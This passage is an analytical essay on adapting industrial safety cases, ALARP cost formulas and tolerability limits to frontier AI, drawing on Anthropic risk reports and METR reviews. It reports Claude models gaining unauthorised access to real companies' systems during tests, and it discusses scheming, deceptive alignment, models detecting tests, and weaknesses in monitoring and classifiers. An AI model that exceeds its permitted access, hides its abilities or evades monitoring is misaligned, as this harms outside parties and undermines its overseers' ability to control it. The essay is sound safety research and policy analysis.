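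In four other tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had given them internet access. The SACE method requires an autonomous system to recognise the boundary of its operating domain, and these models had false information about where that boundary was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of the incidents to January 2026. The company found it only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the relevant records. A mine would discover much sooner that one of its trucks had left the site. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

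Developers of general-purpose AI also know less in advance about what they are building than a truck's designers, who choose its top speed and then check that the truck reaches it. A model's developer chooses the data and the training method, then runs tests to find out what the model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. A hazard log written before training may therefore omit hazards that depend on abilities nobody expected.

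### Tests at release and decisions before it

Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have tried to adopt the safety case from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object that they have adopted the name but left out much of the method. They say most safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) argue that a model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, in which tests such as firing birds into the engine were only one step.

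For an AI model, the earlier decisions include what to remove from the training data, whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read, and how to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with these decisions and continue until the developer retires the model.

Their criticism matters especially under SFAIRP because the cost of a measure depends on when the developer considers it. Removing material about biological weapons from the training data might cost £2 million before training. At release, it would mean training the model again, which might cost £200 million. A developer that starts its safety argument at release could then reject the measure as grossly disproportionate, even though its own delay created most of the cost.

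The comparison with aircraft engines is limited because engineers can calculate roughly how a fan blade will behave from its shape and material, but nobody can calculate how a model will behave from a list of training decisions. A safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests than one for an engine. Some of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise also aimed to cover only deployment decisions. Their point still holds for the claim about diligence, since even perfect test results would not show which measures the developer had rejected.

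They illustrate their approach with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument considers two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, the model is *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it behaves well during training and tests while pursuing other aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

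Another example concerns residual risk. A model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of this knowledge. Training on human ratings makes the model refuse many dangerous requests, but some still succeed. The developer therefore adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risks, including the tendency to flatter users that training on human ratings produces.

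The worked case draws its evidence from published research on various systems, so it shows the form of an argument but does not establish that any particular model is safe. Some of that evidence is also hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. If models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, the rate in ordinary use could be higher. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its own report.

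### If the possible loss is infinite

Feakins and colleagues write that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity in a risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". They propose that ALARP eases this difficulty, because it lets the person responsible for the risk deploy the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

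The cost formula shows whether it does. For a single possible catastrophe, a company may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *F* × Δ*p* × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of the measure and *F* is the disproportion factor, as before. Δ*p* is how much the measure lowers the probability of the catastrophe, and *L* is the money value of the loss.

If *L* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any Δ*p* above zero, and no cost can exceed it. The company must then adopt every measure that helps at all, including the most effective one, which is not to deploy the model. The formula also cannot rank the measures, because halving the probability and lowering it by a billionth have the same infinite value. The company might reply that staying out of the market would leave it to a more reckless rival, and that this would also raise the probability of catastrophe. Both sides of the comparison would then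 be infinite, and it would have no answer. Gross disproportion is a ratio between cost and benefit, so the test needs a benefit with a finite value.

The obvious fix is to cap the loss. Human extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so the loss could be capped at that number of deaths, though this would give no weight to future generations. The next table shows how much the result depends on the cap. It assumes that holding a model back would cost its developer £10 billion in profit, that *F* is 10, and that the value of preventing a death is £2.4 million for everyone in the world.

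| Largest loss considered | Money value | The developer must hold the model back if this lowers the probability by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | £24 billion | 1 in 24 |
| 10 million deaths | £24 trillion | 1 in 24,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | £19,200 trillion | 1 in 19 million |

The last sum follows from the usual reasoning about small risks, although it looks meaningless because it is roughly 200 times what the world produces in a year. At a risk of 1 in 19 million, each person would pay about 12p to avoid the danger. Together they would pay £1 billion, and multiplying this by the disproportion factor gives £10 billion.

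The probabilities are a more serious problem. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 24,000 per release would take about 72,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. No developer will ever have such a record, and expert opinions can easily differ by more than the factor of 800 between the last two rows. A developer could therefore reach either verdict by choosing a cap and a probability that nobody can show to be wrong.

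ALARP is much more useful for measures that take little money or effort, because lesser harms are often enough to justify them. The AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. It could defend that change without estimating the chance of human extinction, because the model had already affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. The same reasoning supports monitoring agents, limiting which passwords they have, and asking a person to approve payments. Feakins and colleagues are right that a developer should record and justify such decisions. But comparing costs and benefits cannot settle whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe.

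### Does the tolerability limit then do all the work?

A tolerability limit caps the probability of a given harm regardless of the cost of prevention, which avoids the problem of pricing an enormous loss. However, existing limits are unsuitable for general-purpose AI. HSE's limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everybody would be exactly at that limit, although the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. HSE's separate figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people allows a higher probability, 1 in 5,000 a year, and HSE warned against applying it to very different risks.

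Somebody would have to choose a new limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of stating one. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* describes something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as giving substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Risk thresholds are more principled because they limit what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

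An example with invented numbers shows how a risk limit can set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills thousands. Without AI, 20 groups a year make a serious attempt and each has a one in a million chance of success, so the yearly risk is 1 in 50,000. A model that made every group five times as likely to succeed would raise the risk to the limit, so the capability threshold is a fivefold increase, and a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards. But if there are 200 such groups, the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000 before anyone uses the model. That is already above the limit, so the limit would have to apply to the increase in risk instead of the total.

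Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. They also worry that a strict threshold would encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. However, a threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it wants to sell the product. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold.

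A limit that only informs decisions is weaker than HSE's tolerability limit. Companies' own limits may be weaker still, because a company can rewrite them, while a mine operator cannot rewrite HSE's limit for workers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also updated two of its capability thresholds between its February and August risk reports. These changes may have been sensible.

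It can also be difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined the danger that models might automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

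The decision whether to release a model at all must therefore depend mainly on the limit. If a regulator could set and enforce one, the SFAIRP duty would still require developers to keep adopting reasonably practicable measures when the risk is below it. Without an enforceable limit, a developer can meet the duty as it understands it and still release a model that most people would consider unacceptably dangerous.

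### York's BIG argument

One way to make the problem smaller is to assess the model separately from the products that contain it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for this, whose initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked parts:

- an ethics argument, about who benefits and who bears the risk;
- a system argument, about the whole product in its setting, based on SACE;
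- an argument for any model trained for one purpose, based on AMLAS;
- an argument for any general-purpose model, about its dangerous capabilities and the controls on them.

A safety argument for the whole system supplies much of what a general-purpose model lacks. If a hospital uses a model only to draft appointment letters, and a clerk reads every letter, the system has a task, an operating domain and a fairly short list of hazards. The hospital can go through the hazards and weigh the safety measures for each in the ordinary way.

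Developers can also measure a hazard more easily when they know the setting. Habli and colleagues describe a model trained to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can harm patients. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of cases, while the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers changed how they trained the model and cut this to 8%. For a SFAIRP argument, they would also have to explain why they stopped at 8%, but they would know what they were trying to reduce. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot measure hazards this way for every drug, patient and ward that users might ask about.

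Some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, is worrying in any setting. Habli and colleagues want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that models do not behave this way, and to assess the risk of harm as soon as the setting is known. This division of labour is sensible and fits laws that place separate duties on suppliers and operators. The hospital still depends on the developer's half of the argument, which it cannot check.

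Under ALARP, it does not matter whether the people at risk gain anything. The ethics part of the BIG argument requires a fair distribution of benefits and tolerable residual risks, and rules out arrangements in which some groups bear only the risks. A catastrophic model would endanger billions of people who had never used it, so its developer would find it very hard to show that these conditions were met.

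The structure proposed by Habli and colleagues sets no numerical limit for catastrophic risk. Confidence that the developers have identified every hazardous scenario is fundamental to the structure, but it provides no way to gain that confidence for a model with no defined use. Habli and colleagues say that research on safety arguments for frontier models is at an early stage, and call for case studies of real systems.

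### Safe because the models are limited

Anthropic's August report is the closest thing to a real case study. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. These include claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. The section concludes that the risk is low.

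In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

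The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

An AI system with limited abilities may be safe even if its safeguards are poor. Those limits are good evidence about the present risk, but they do not show that the developer has maintained proper safeguards, and the argument fails when the system becomes more capable. Almost every new release is more capable than the last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The main reason for believing that the risk is low is therefore becoming both weaker and harder to check.

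Anthropic did not set out to make a SFAIRP argument, and none of its eight claims is that it took every measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. The report would need such claims about diligence to serve as a SFAIRP argument, and METR's findings would make them hard to add. If the evidence cannot rule out misalignment, the developer cannot estimate how much a further safeguard would reduce the danger. If the monitoring has known weaknesses, the developer has to explain why correcting them was not reasonably practicable. METR did not show that Anthropic had rejected any reasonably practicable measure. But under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, the burden of proof would be on the developer, so this uncertainty would count against it.

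The report also disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. According to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Regularly checking that a safeguard is switched on takes little effort. Safety engineers would expect such checks at any chemical plant, and a developer would struggle to argue that they are impracticable.

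The ratings are too vague to compare with a limit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. If the largest loss were 10 million deaths, the developer could have to give up £10 billion in profit at the first probability but would not at the second.

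Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Commercial secrecy need not prevent a SFAIRP argument, because operators of hazardous plants already submit confidential safety cases to HSE. But there the regulator sees the evidence, and the company cannot veto its conclusions.
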